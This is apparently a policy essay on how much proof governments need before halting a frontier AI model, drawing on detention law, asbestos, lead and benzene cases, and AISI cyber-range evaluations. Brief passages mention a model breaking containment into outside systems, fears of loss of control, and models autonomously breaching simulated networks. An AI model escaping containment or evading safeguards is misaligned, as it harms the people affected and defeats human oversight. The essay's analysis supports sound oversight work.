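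In 1971 the legal scholar Laurence Tribe proposed a version of the formula that counts the value of correct decisions as well as mistakes. Jellema uses a fictional law for detaining repeat violent offenders for up to two years to show how much the result depends on the values chosen. When he assumed that failing to detain a dangerous person was ten times worse than detaining a harmless one, he got a bar of about 10%, which he considered far too low. He then made the two mistakes nearly equal and got about 50%. A sceptic could say that he chose the answer first and the values afterwards. Still, under this method, anyone who wants a 50% bar has to say how bad they think a mistaken detention is.

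People who stand to lose from different mistakes disagree about the values. In a survey that Jellema cites, psychiatrists and former mental patients compared mistakes in the use of physical restraints in hospitals. The median patient thought one unnecessary restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it. The median psychiatrist thought one such failure was as bad as seven unnecessary restraints. In the formula, those answers give bars of 99% and 12.5%. AI developers and the people whom a catastrophe would harm could easily disagree as much, so the legislature should set the values instead of leaving them to each official.

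The main reason to think that H will often be much larger than C is that the government can lift a halt but cannot reverse deaths. Some costs of a halt outlast the halt, though. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models permanently damaged relations with American allies and the reputation of American technology. Nobody can know after a few months that the damage is permanent, but Mowshowitz wants the government to have a strong halt power, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the cost of using it.

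False alarms can also make later warnings less effective. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of false warnings, presumably because residents had learned to ignore warnings. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a real $1 trillion AI emergency later, and that a false alarm now makes the next halt order 20 percentage points less likely to work. That adds $20 billion in expected harm (0.1 × 0.2 × $1 trillion), twice the direct cost of the halt. Including it in C raises the bar for a $1 trillion catastrophe from 1% to about 3%. A missed emergency would damage trust too, which offsets some of this increase.

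### The case for a low bar

Supporters of a low bar argue that a small chance of an enormous loss is worth paying to avoid. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, made this argument in *Catastrophe* (2004) about a physics experiment that some people feared might destroy the Earth. He valued human extinction at a loss of $600 trillion. If the annual chance of disaster was one in 10 million, the expected loss was $60 million a year, enough to affect whether the experiment was worth running.

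The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reaches a similar position more cautiously. He rejects the principle that governments should act against any possible danger, because most precautions create dangers of their own. But he accepts a narrower version for catastrophes. If officials cannot put a probability on a catastrophe, they may reasonably choose the option with the least bad worst case, provided that it is not too burdensome and does not create a comparable danger. He also argues that when a harm is irreversible, keeping options open justifies some sacrifice.

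The formula supports them when the stakes are large. With $1 trillion at stake and a halt that costs $10 billion, a 50% bar would make sense only if halts worked about 1% of the time. An official who waited for a preponderance of the evidence would leave a model running even at a 40% risk, when the expected loss is $400 billion.

The problem is that the bar falls towards zero as the imagined harm grows. If the harm is Posner's $600 trillion, a chance of about one in 60,000 would justify a $10 billion halt. No evidence about AI can reliably distinguish that chance from one in 600,000, so almost any frontier model might qualify. Sunstein's objection to general precaution then applies, because a halt has risks too. It could leave hospitals or power companies without a tool for finding weaknesses in their software, which an enemy might then exploit. Officials who count tiny chances of catastrophe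 from AI should also count those from a halt.

### The case for a high bar

American law usually requires strong proof before the government restrains someone for what they might do. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the Constitution requires at least clear and convincing evidence to commit someone to a mental hospital indefinitely against their will. The Court rejected the lower standard, a preponderance of the evidence, because it would make the patient and the state share the risk of error equally, although a mistake would hurt the patient more. It did not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never meet that standard, even for people who badly needed treatment.

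*United States v. Salerno* (1987) concerned two alleged Mafia leaders held without bail because they were dangerous. The law allowed this only if the government showed by clear and convincing evidence that no release conditions would keep other people safe. The Court upheld the law 6–3, relying partly on that standard and partly on other safeguards, such as a prompt hearing and a limit to serious crimes.

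These cases support a high bar for AI only if a mistaken halt does more harm than a missed emergency. In *Addington*, the Court thought a mistaken commitment could harm the patient more than a failure to commit would harm the state. For a model that might kill thousands of people, the missed emergency could easily be worse. A company also has no bodily liberty to lose. The Court rejected the criminal standard because psychiatric predictions might be too uncertain to meet it, and this reasoning helps the government here because predictions about AI are at least as uncertain.

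The Court has also accepted less proof when someone has already done something dangerous. In *Jones v. United States* (1983), it allowed the indefinite commitment of a man acquitted of attempted theft by reason of insanity, although he had proved his insanity only by a preponderance of the evidence. His acquittal established that he had committed a crime, which was evidence that he was dangerous. By analogy, a legislature might require less proof to halt a model that had already broken into outside systems than to halt one that had only done badly on a test.

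A stronger argument for a high bar is that officials may misuse a low one. The US government barred Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, four months before it forced the company to suspend its models, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, says a weaker shutdown power might make sense for people who do not trust the executive branch. He points out that a president who disliked an AI company could easily abuse a shutdown power.

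The formula treats p as an honest estimate, but an official who wants to punish a company can claim a 2% chance of catastrophe, and it is very hard to prove that the true figure is 0.1%. A false claim that catastrophe is more likely than not is much easier to expose. However, a legislature could keep the low probability threshold and still demand strong proof of the underlying facts. For example, the government might have to show by clear and convincing evidence that the model had passed a particular weapons test, and then argue only that this creates a 2% risk. This would deter invented emergencies, but it would also protect Model B, whose danger nobody has yet been able to determine.

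Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the power would do much good. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls it "very unlikely" that officials could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He expects companies to meet the government's minimum and stop competing on safety. He adds that American restrictions do not bind Chinese developers, and he blames strict rules for America's lack of a commercial drone industry. He also warns that a kill switch for any information technology threatens free speech. Similar fears helped defeat a 2010 proposal for an emergency "kill switch" for the internet.

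Two of Thierer's points fit directly into the formula, since slow or easily evaded halts prevent less harm and losing ground to China adds to the cost. But these effects would have to be very large to justify a high bar for the worst catastrophes. If halts worked only one time in ten and each mistaken one cost $30 billion, the bar for a $1 trillion catastrophe would be 23%. His drone example concerns years of approvals and paperwork, which is weak evidence about a power that officials might use once in several years. According to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, Thierer would let experiments proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat. He could accept a narrow emergency power on those terms, depending on how much proof of the threat he would require.

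### A bar that rises with time

The third position is to accept weak proof for a short halt and demand more for a longer one. Criminal procedure already works this way. Police can arrest someone on probable cause. Under *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975), a judge must confirm probable cause before the state can hold someone for an extended period after a warrantless arrest. Holding a defendant until trial because he is dangerous takes clear and convincing evidence under the law in *Salerno*, and sending him to prison takes proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

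The formula supports a higher bar for longer halts because they cost more. Jellema compares a three-day detention that might prevent a killing with a two-year detention that might prevent a minor assault. With plausible values, the bar is 9% for the first and 91% for the second. These cases differ in both harm and length, so the next table varies each separately, assuming that a halt costs $100 million a day.

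| Length of halt | Bar if $10 billion is at stake | Bar if $1 trillion is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 9% | 0.1% |
| 45 days | 31% | 0.4% |
| 100 days | 50% | 1% |
| 1 year | 78% | 3.5% |

For the smaller catastrophe, the bar rises from well below probable cause to about clear and convincing evidence, while for the larger one it stays well below reasonable suspicion. A law that required clear and convincing evidence of catastrophe for every long halt would therefore be too strict for the larger catastrophes, which matter most.

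The table overstates the value of short halts, because its figures are calculated as if each halt prevented the whole harm. A ten-day halt may only delay a catastrophe by ten days, unless officials learn something or the developer fixes the problem. A 5% chance that a model will cause $100 billion of harm is too low to justify a 100-day halt, for which the bar is 9%. But if ten days of testing would show whether the danger was real, officials could order a ten-day halt, at a cost of $1 billion, and extend it only if the tests confirmed the danger. The expected cost would be about $1.5 billion, compared with $5 billion if they did nothing.

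They might do better still by testing the model while people keep using it. If the catastrophe is equally likely on any of the next 100 days, the expected loss from ten more days of use is $0.5 billion, half the cost of the short halt. A short halt is worth more when the danger is immediate, or when the developer is about to do something irreversible, such as publishing the model for anyone to download.

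Kaplow argues that preliminary decisions have no fixed bar because the right bar depends on the evidence itself, so a weaker case can deserve to go forward when a stronger one does not. For example, a weak suspicion that a two-day test could resolve may justify a short halt better than a stronger suspicion that no available test could resolve.

Mowshowitz wants the government to "take it down first" and let the developer challenge the order quickly in court. The standard of proof also rises under this approach if the court demands more proof than the official did. The main risk is that repeated renewals make the temporary order permanent in practice. Regular review reduces this risk only if the government has to prove more each time, and the FRONTIER Act sets no higher standard for renewals.

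In the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, Congress lowered the bar for a similar temporary power. Under a 2002 law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could detain food if it had "credible evidence or information" that the food threatened serious harm to health or death. The 2011 Act required only "reason to believe" that the food was adulterated or misbranded, which includes food prepared in dirty conditions or sold with a misleading label. Congress therefore lowered the danger threshold as well as the standard of proof. A detention still lasted no more than 30 days, and the government had to go to court to keep the food off the market for longer.

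The FDA had rarely if ever used the old power, but it soon used the new one. In 2013 it detained sports supplements containing DMAA, a stimulant it linked to heart attacks, at their manufacturer's site in Dallas. The company destroyed the supplements, worth more than $8 million at retail, before any court had ruled. The FDA publicised only a few detentions in the first years, so the lower bar does not seem to have led to widespread use.

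The episode suggests that a low bar does not have to produce constant false alarms if orders expire quickly. But it is weak evidence about the standard of proof, because Congress changed the danger threshold at the same time. The stakes were also far smaller than they would be with a frontier model. The company gave up before a court decided the case, so the higher bar for a longer restriction did not protect it. An AI developer might likewise abandon a model during a provisional order if its customers had already left.

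### The dispute over 50 deaths and $1 billion

The bills' minimum harm became a public dispute in October 2026, after Politico published Anthropic's AEGIS draft. Mowshowitz collected the criticism in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the government would have to meet an "absurdly high bar". It would have to show an imminent risk of the minimum harm and explain, without any deference from the court, why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. The court would then have to consider how a halt would harm the developer and others, but the draft listed no considerations in favour of a halt.

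Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics that the company had taken the threshold directly from California law, and that it would not shield companies from liability or limit the government's other powers. He argued that a halt power needs protection against abuse, but that the bar cannot be so high that the government never uses the power. He conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" but offered no new figure for deaths or damage. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

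The two men were partly discussing different things. Calvin objected mainly to the conditions added on top of the threshold, while Cimino defended the threshold and, separately, the need for a meaningful standard. Under the cost-of-error rule, Calvin's complaint about what the court must consider is the more serious one, because a judge who weighs C but not H will refuse too many halts wherever the threshold is. The draft takes some account of H by requiring a risk of catastrophe before the judge weighs anything, but it does not require the judge to treat a possible million deaths differently from a possible 51.

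Mowshowitz criticizes the figures themselves. He says the break-in at Hugging Face caused neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion in damage, so it would not trigger anything, although any reasonable person would want the developer to report it. His example is a stronger objection to using the threshold for reporting than to using it for a halt, and Cimino says the draft separately requires reports when a model breaks containment and enters outside systems. The draft's test for a halt concerns the harm a model might cause next. A break-in that did little damage could still be good evidence that the same model might do far more.

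Under the formula, whether $1 billion is too high depends on the order. For a complete halt costing $10 billion, the figure is if anything too low, because once the cost of justified halts is counted, no probability of $1 billion in damage would justify the expense. For a narrower order, it may be too high. Making a developer switch off one dangerous feature might cost $10 million, and even a 10% chance of $200 million in damage would justify that. A legislature could set a lower minimum for such orders and a higher one for a full shutdown, but the bills use a single figure for every order, from a restriction on one use to a complete suspension.

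## Predictions of harm: what environmental and safety law accepts as proof

An official who halts an AI model before it has hurt anyone relies on a prediction. American courts have judged predictions of harm since the 1970s, mostly in cases about pollution and dangerous workplaces. Many environmental laws let the government act against something that may "endanger" people. An endangerment finding is a regulator's formal decision that something meets this standard.

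In early cases over asbestos and lead, courts rejected companies' arguments that the government had to prove actual harm, or at least that harm was probable.

### A cancer risk nobody could measure

In 1955 the Reserve Mining Company began processing iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota. It discharged about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to Duluth and several other towns. In 1973, a year into a federal pollution lawsuit, the government and its allies argued that the waste contained fibres much like asbestos. The trial judge agreed and ordered the plant to close immediately. The company appealed, and the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ruled unanimously in *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975).

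Strong evidence showed that breathing a lot of asbestos causes cancer. Irving Selikoff, the plaintiffs' main medical witness, had studied asbestos workers and found three to four times the expected number of cancer deaths. Some of Reserve's fibres could not be meaningfully distinguished from a known type of asbestos, and Silver Bay's air contained more fibres than St Paul's.

Most of the other facts were uncertain:

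- Fibre counts were so unreliable that they could show only that fibres were present, not how many.
- Nobody knew what level of exposure was safe.
- Asbestos cancers take at least 20 years to develop, and the plant had not been running that long when the trial began.
- Studies linked cancer to breathing asbestos, but it was unclear whether swallowing it in water did any harm. A court-ordered study of tissue from dead Duluth residents found virtually no fibres from the plant.

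Experts tried to fill these gaps with calculations and got very different answers. One calculated that a Duluth resident swallowed about two-thirds as many fibres in 18 years as an asbestos worker did in four. He assumed 25 million fibres per litre, twice the average the trial judge had found. The company's expert thought people would need to drink water with several hundred million fibres per litre for 60 years to match a worker's exposure.

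Arnold Brown, an expert appointed by the trial court, said that as a scientist he could not predict that anyone would get cancer, but as a physician he thought a known cause of human cancer did not belong in the air or drinking water.

The Eighth Circuit largely followed him. It said that harm was not more likely than not, but the evidence gave rise to "a reasonable medical concern for the public health". That was enough to show the discharge was "endangering" people under the water pollution law of the time, so the court could order Reserve to stop it. But the court reversed the order to close the plant immediately because the danger was not imminent. The plant employed more than 3,000 people and produced about 12% of the country's iron ore. The court gave Reserve a reasonable time to move its waste disposal onto land, but required it to start reducing its air emissions at once because the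 evidence of harm from breathing the fibres was stronger.

The court therefore required less proof for a gradual change than for a shutdown. One weakness in its reasoning is that it set "unpredictable health effects" against "clearly predictable" economic losses, as if certainty made the losses count for more. Under the cost-of-error rule, a certain loss of $1 billion counts the same as a 10% chance of losing $10 billion.

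The court also criticised the trial judge's finding that the plant "substantially" endangered health, because the word "in no way measures the danger in terms of either probabilities or consequences". An AI law that refers only to a "material" risk has the same problem.

### Lead in gasoline

In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline to an average of 0.5 grams a gallon over five years. The Clean Air Act let the agency restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The EPA had found that lead from cars presented "a significant risk of harm" to people in cities, especially children.

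Refiners and makers of lead additives challenged the rule in court. A panel of three judges struck it down by two votes to one, reasoning that the only convincing proof of potential harm was harm that had already happened. The full D.C. Circuit reversed the panel five to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). *Precautionary Controls* (1976), a comment in the Environmental Law Reporter, noted how deeply the judges disagreed.

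Both sides accepted that large amounts of lead are poisonous and that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. They disagreed about whether people absorbed enough of this airborne lead to matter, since everyone also takes in lead from food and some children eat old paint.

The EPA first calculated how much lead a person would have to absorb from the air to reach a blood level of 40 micrograms per 100 grams, which it treated as a warning level. In an earlier experiment, a man who swallowed 600 micrograms of lead a day had reached that level. The body absorbs about 10% of the lead in food, so he was absorbing 60 micrograms a day. Someone with an ordinary diet might absorb 30 from food, and would need another 30 from the air to reach the warning level.

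The EPA assumed that an adult breathes 20 cubic metres of air a day and absorbs 30% of the lead in it. Air with 5 micrograms of lead per cubic metre would then supply the missing 30 micrograms (20 × 5 × 0.3), and parts of several large cities had that much lead in their air. The result depended heavily on the assumptions. At 17%, the lowest absorption rate the agency considered, the same air would supply only 17 micrograms.

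Field studies gave mixed results. Within a city, people who breathed more lead had more of it in their blood, but comparisons between cities showed no such pattern. The EPA attributed this to diet, which varied too much from city to city and which none of the studies had measured. Two laboratory experiments that took diet into account found that lead in the air raised blood lead levels by about as much as the EPA had calculated.

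The agency also theorized that young children were likely swallowing lead from cars. City dust contained a lot of lead, most of it apparently from exhaust, and about half of children between one and three ate things that were not food, including dirt. The manufacturers objected that nobody had shown that children were actually swallowing lead from this source.

### Why the court let the lead rule stand

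The manufacturers first argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm. The D.C. Circuit replied that a hurricane endangers a town even if the town escapes damage. A law about danger lets the government act before the damage happens.

Their fallback argument was that harm must at least be probable. The court held that danger does not require a fixed probability of harm, and that a small chance of a great harm can endanger people as much as a large chance of a small one. This test is half of the cost-of-error rule, because it lowers the required probability as the harm grows but leaves out the cost of acting.

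The manufacturers also wanted the EPA to show that lead from cars was dangerous "in and of itself". The court gave the example of a person who gets 30 micrograms of blood lead from the air and 30 from food. Neither amount would be dangerous alone, but the total would be. If the EPA had to judge each source separately, it could never regulate either.

The most important part of the ruling for AI is about what evidence an agency may use. The EPA could draw conclusions from "suspected, but not completely substantiated, relationships between facts", from trends, from theoretical projections based on imperfect data, and from preliminary results. A reasonable hypothesis, such as the one about dust, could help support the rule. No single study had to prove the case, because many inconclusive studies can be convincing together. But the agency could not act on "hunches or wild guesses", and it had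 to explain its reasoning.

The court asked only whether the rule had a rational basis, and it might well have also upheld a decision to leave lead in gasoline. *Ethyl* therefore does not show that the evidence proved the danger, or even that it required the EPA to act.

The EPA turned out to be right about lead. A national survey found that average blood lead in Americans fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, as lead in gasoline declined. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now treats 3.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of a child's blood as a reason for follow-up, less than a tenth of the EPA's old warning level. The fear about Lake Superior has less support, since studies of Duluth in the following years found no clear rise in cancer from the water, although such cancers can take decades to appear. A standard that accepts a reasonable hypothesis will sometimes lead the government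 to act against harms that would not have occurred.

### "May reasonably be anticipated to endanger"

In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to adopt the court's reasoning in *Ethyl*. The new test was whether, in the EPA administrator's judgment, emissions cause or contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The House committee responsible for the bill wrote that it meant to endorse the majority opinion and let the agency assess risks without waiting for proof of harm.

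"May" lowers the required likelihood, "reasonably" rules out guesses, and "anticipated" means the harm can be in the future. "Contribute" means a source need not be dangerous on its own, and "in his judgment" means the administrator, not the court, weighs uncertain evidence.

Congress put similar wording into several parts of the Act. One of them had previously covered only pollutants with an "adverse effect" on health, which the D.C. Circuit had read as requiring actual harm. That provision leads to national standards and state plans, so Congress was now willing to impose large costs based on a prediction.

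### "May present an imminent and substantial endangerment"

The federal hazardous waste statute, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, has an emergency test much closer to what an AI law might use. It lets the EPA or a private citizen ask a judge to order action against waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to health or the environment". Courts have interpreted nearly every word:

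- **"May present"** requires only a reasonable prospect of danger. The law originally said "is presenting", and Congress changed it in 1980. In *Maine People's Alliance v. Mallinckrodt* (2006), a federal appeals court upheld an order making a company pay for a study of mercury it had released into a river, although nobody had proved that the mercury had injured anyone.
- **"Imminent"** describes the threat. The Supreme Court explained in *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996) that the threat must be present now, although people may not feel its effects until later.
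- **"Substantial"** means serious. In *Interfaith Community Organization v. Honeywell* (2005), a case about chromium waste in New Jersey, an appeals court refused to make the plaintiffs put a number on the danger.
- **"Endangerment"** means a threatened harm, as it did in the lead case.

In *Meghrig*, KFC removed contaminated soil from a restaurant site and then sued earlier owners for the cost. It lost because the waste no longer threatened anyone when it sued. Buried waste that may reach a town's wells in ten years would be different, because the threat already exists.

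This reading would help the government argue that the FRONTIER Act's "imminent catastrophic risk" covers catastrophes that may be years away. But a developer could cite the asbestos case, in which the Eighth Circuit said that the danger from Reserve's plant was not imminent, although people were breathing the fibres every day. The court also said that "endangering" requires less risk than "imminent and substantial endangerment".

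A hazardous waste order often requires a company to investigate or clean up while its other business continues. Judges may be less willing to read "imminent" broadly when an order would shut down a company's main product.

### When courts demanded more

Workplace safety law has been stricter. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high doses, but the agency had little evidence about its effects at 10 parts per million. It assumed that no level of a cancer-causing chemical was safe and set the lowest limit it considered feasible.

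The Supreme Court rejected the new limit by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. No opinion won a majority. Justice Stevens, writing for four justices, said that OSHA first had to show that workers more likely than not faced a "significant risk" of serious harm.

Stevens wrote that, for example, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline fumes significant. He added that the agency did not need anything close to scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

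The opinion therefore combined an ordinary standard of proof with a fairly low danger threshold. OSHA had to show only that benzene probably posed a significant risk, not that it would probably kill a given worker. The agency erred by assuming the risk instead of estimating it.

OSHA set the limit at 1 part per million again in 1987, this time with an estimate that a working lifetime of exposure at 10 parts per million would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated in 1989 that the ten-year delay before OSHA reissued the limit with better evidence would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths.

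OSHA's next emergency rule failed despite a numerical estimate of the harm. The agency can issue a temporary standard without first asking for public comments if workers face a "grave danger" and the standard is "necessary" to protect them. In November 1983 it used this power to cut the limit on asbestos in workplace air from 2 fibres per cubic centimetre to 0.5. It estimated that exposure during the six months of the emergency standard would otherwise cause about 80 deaths.

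A federal appeals court struck down OSHA's emergency asbestos standard in *Asbestos Information Association v. OSHA* (1984). The court accepted that asbestos kills, but it found OSHA's estimate of the effect of six months' exposure speculative because the agency had based it on studies of people exposed for many years. Outside experts had also had no chance to challenge the calculation. The court was not convinced that an emergency standard was necessary, since OSHA could have achieved much of the benefit by enforcing its existing rules.

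A court rejected OSHA's emergency limit on asbestos even though asbestos was one of the best-documented hazards in industry, which makes the case the most worrying precedent for an AI halt. In 1986, after the usual public comments, OSHA adopted a permanent limit of 0.2 fibres per cubic centimetre of air, which was stricter than the emergency limit.

If officials count only the harm that a short emergency order prevents while it lasts, the danger will look small. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next year, spread evenly over the year. The chance during a 45-day order is about 0.25%. A legislature can avoid this problem by requiring officials to assess how dangerous it would be to let the activity continue, instead of how many deaths the order would prevent.

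### The greenhouse gas finding

The largest endangerment finding concerned climate change. In 2003 the EPA refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, partly because the science was uncertain. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency 5–4 in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). It held that scientific uncertainty could justify declining to decide only if it was so great that the agency could not make a reasoned judgment, and that the agency then had to say so.

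In 2009 the EPA concluded that emissions from new vehicles "contribute to the greenhouse gas air pollution that endangers public health and welfare", as quoted in Akin Gump's *EPA's Rescission of GHG Endangerment Finding Sets Up a High‑Stakes Legal Fight* (2026). The agency relied mainly on large research reviews by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and two American scientific bodies, and considered about 380,000 public comments.

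Industry groups and several states sued, complaining that the EPA had not specified the concentration of greenhouse gases, or the amount of warming, at which the danger began. The federal appeals court in Washington unanimously upheld the finding in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012). Citing its earlier decision on lead, the court held that the Clean Air Act did not require such a number. Opponents then asked the agency to reconsider, and the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all refused, according to Bloomberg Law's *Key Climate Finding on Greenhouse Gases Gets New Look on Appeal* (2023).

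The second Trump administration changed course. On 12 February 2026 the EPA repealed the finding and all federal greenhouse gas standards for motor vehicles, as Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) explains. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) identifies three legal arguments behind the repeal:

- the law covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure;
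- vehicle emissions do not cause or contribute to the danger on their own;
- the EPA must consider the cost and effectiveness of regulation before it makes an endangerment finding.

None of these arguments depends on whether the climate is warming. The second resembles the "in and of itself" argument that the lead manufacturers lost in 1976, and it looks harder to make now that the statute covers emissions that merely "contribute". The third would make the cost of acting part of the finding. The cost-of-error rule supports considering cost at some point, but a regulator can do that when choosing the remedy.

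Seventeen health, environmental and other organisations, led by the American Public Health Association, filed the first lawsuit, according to Courthouse News. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* gives the filing date as 18 February. States and industry groups later filed their own petitions, according to E&E News' *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*.

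The case has moved slowly, partly at the challengers' request. According to the Climate Litigation Database, some of them asked the court in April to put off planning the main written arguments until the EPA had answered requests to reconsider the repeal. *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (Lotshaw, 2026) reported that on 5 October the court refused to suspend the repeal while a group of young people pursued their challenge. The order left the repeal in force without deciding whether it was lawful.

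After repeated challenges to the finding's science failed, a new administration repealed it with arguments about what the statute meant. An AI law would be less vulnerable to such a repeal if it stated whether officials must consider costs before finding an emergency, and whether a model that adds to a danger counts even if it would not be dangerous alone.

### What AI evidence lacks

The pollution findings relied on evidence that officials mostly lack for AI. Scientists knew roughly how much lead or asbestos made people ill (the dose-response relationship). They could measure how much was in people's air or blood, or at least compare a polluted place with a clean one. For AI, no study shows how the chance of a catastrophe rises with a model's abilities, and nobody can measure how many people would misuse a model if they could.

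Scientists could count the harm that heavy exposure to lead or asbestos had caused, and they had to work out whether lighter exposure did some of the same damage. For AI, officials have to reason in the other direction, from tests and small incidents to a much larger event that has never happened.

A one-in-a-thousand risk, the example used in the Benzene case, is harder to prove for an AI model than for a chemical. If a chemical gives each of a million workers a one-in-a-thousand chance of fatal cancer, about 1,000 of them will die, and researchers can compare their death rate with that of other workers. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people, the expected loss is also 1,000 deaths, but there is a 99.9% chance that nobody dies and researchers have nothing to count. A few years without a catastrophe would not show that the risk was zero, and officials could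 not show that it was one in a thousand rather than one in a million.

Decision-makers in the older cases also had much more time, and an official with 45 days could not gather nearly as much evidence. The EPA spent almost three years on the lead rule, published three reports on the health evidence, and built a record of more than 10,000 pages. The trial judge in the asbestos case heard more than 100 witnesses over nine months.

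Those long proceedings also led to fairly mild measures. The EPA phased lead down over several years, and Reserve kept its plant open. A halt order is more like the immediate closure that the Eighth Circuit reversed. But a provisional order ends within weeks, and the court objected to an immediate shutdown only where there was no "reasonable risk of imminent or actual harm". If officials could show that a model might cause a disaster within days, the Reserve case would support them.

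### The reply from *Ethyl*

Supporters of an AI halt power can answer that the D.C. Circuit also had incomplete evidence. The judges explained why nobody could have better proof about lead. Heavy emissions had lasted only 15 to 20 years, while the feared effects might take a lifetime to appear. Everyone breathed the lead, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. They also struggled to separate it from lead in food, and they could not ethically give people dangerous doses.

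Evidence about AI faces similar obstacles. The newest models have been in use for only months, and nobody can let someone build a biological weapon to see whether a model helps. The evidence could be better in one respect, because testers can run the same model thousands of times under controlled conditions, while the EPA could not run such experiments on children.

The reply is strongest where officials can break a prediction into steps and gather evidence for each, as the EPA did with dust. Suppose they fear that a model will help a novice make a deadly virus. They would need to show that the model gives accurate instructions, that its safeguards do not reliably block them, that people who want such a weapon can get access to the model, and that a novice could do the laboratory work. They can test the first two directly. A finding that documents most of the steps and explains the remaining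 doubt would closely resemble the one the court accepted.

The Eighth Circuit's asbestos ruling is a weaker precedent for acting on fears that a model will escape human control and cause a catastrophe on its own. The court acted on an "acceptable but unproved medical theory", but its own expert, Brown, considered that theory reasonable, and it was already known that asbestos could cause cancer. Specialists still disagree about how likely a loss of control is and how it would lead to mass deaths. A statute could have a standing panel of independent scientists judge whether the theory behind a proposed halt is reasonable, much as Brown did for the court.

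Officials could also publish their general evidence and their methods for estimating risk before any emergency, and let critics respond. In an emergency, they would then only have to show quickly how the evidence and methods apply to a particular model. That would address one of the main objections to OSHA's estimate of 80 deaths, that outside experts had no chance to examine it before the agency relied on it.

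## Test results: what capability evaluations can prove

An alarming result on a capability evaluation may be what first makes officials consider a halt. But a score describes what a model did in an artificial setting, while an emergency finding concerns harm in the real world. To get from one to the other, an official has to establish five things:

1. The model really did the task.
2. It could do the same outside the test.
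3. Someone would use it that way, or it would act on its own.
4. Safeguards would fail to stop it.
5. The harm would reach the size set by the statute, and soon enough to count.

A capability evaluation mainly helps establish that the model did the task. Realistic tests also give some idea of what it could do elsewhere, and testers can check separately whether a model attacks unprompted or people can get around its safeguards. No test shows how many people want to misuse a model or how much damage they would do. For that, officials need intelligence reports, police work and specialists in the relevant weapon or industry.

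Suppose, for illustration, that officials put the five claims at 95%, 50%, 30%, 20% and 10%, each assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 0.3%. Proving that the model did the task would hardly change that figure, but proving that it could do the same outside the test would double it. With $1 trillion at stake and a halt costing $100 million a day, a 0.3% chance justifies a ten-day halt under the cost-of-error rule, but not a 45-day one.

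Multiplying odds this way can make almost any danger look negligible. A catastrophe might happen in several ways, and an official who multiplies the odds for only one will miss the rest. The claims also affect each other, since a model that can break into well-defended networks will attract more people who want to misuse it.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and tells models to break into them. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published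 in May, reports that a newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it.

The last column of the table gives a 95% interval for each result, which is the range of true success rates reasonably consistent with that result.

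| Model | Range | Successful runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer Mythos Preview was twice as good. If the two versions were equally capable, chance would produce a gap at least this large in more than a third of such comparisons. But the improvement was probably real, because the newer version also solved a second range that no model had completed before.

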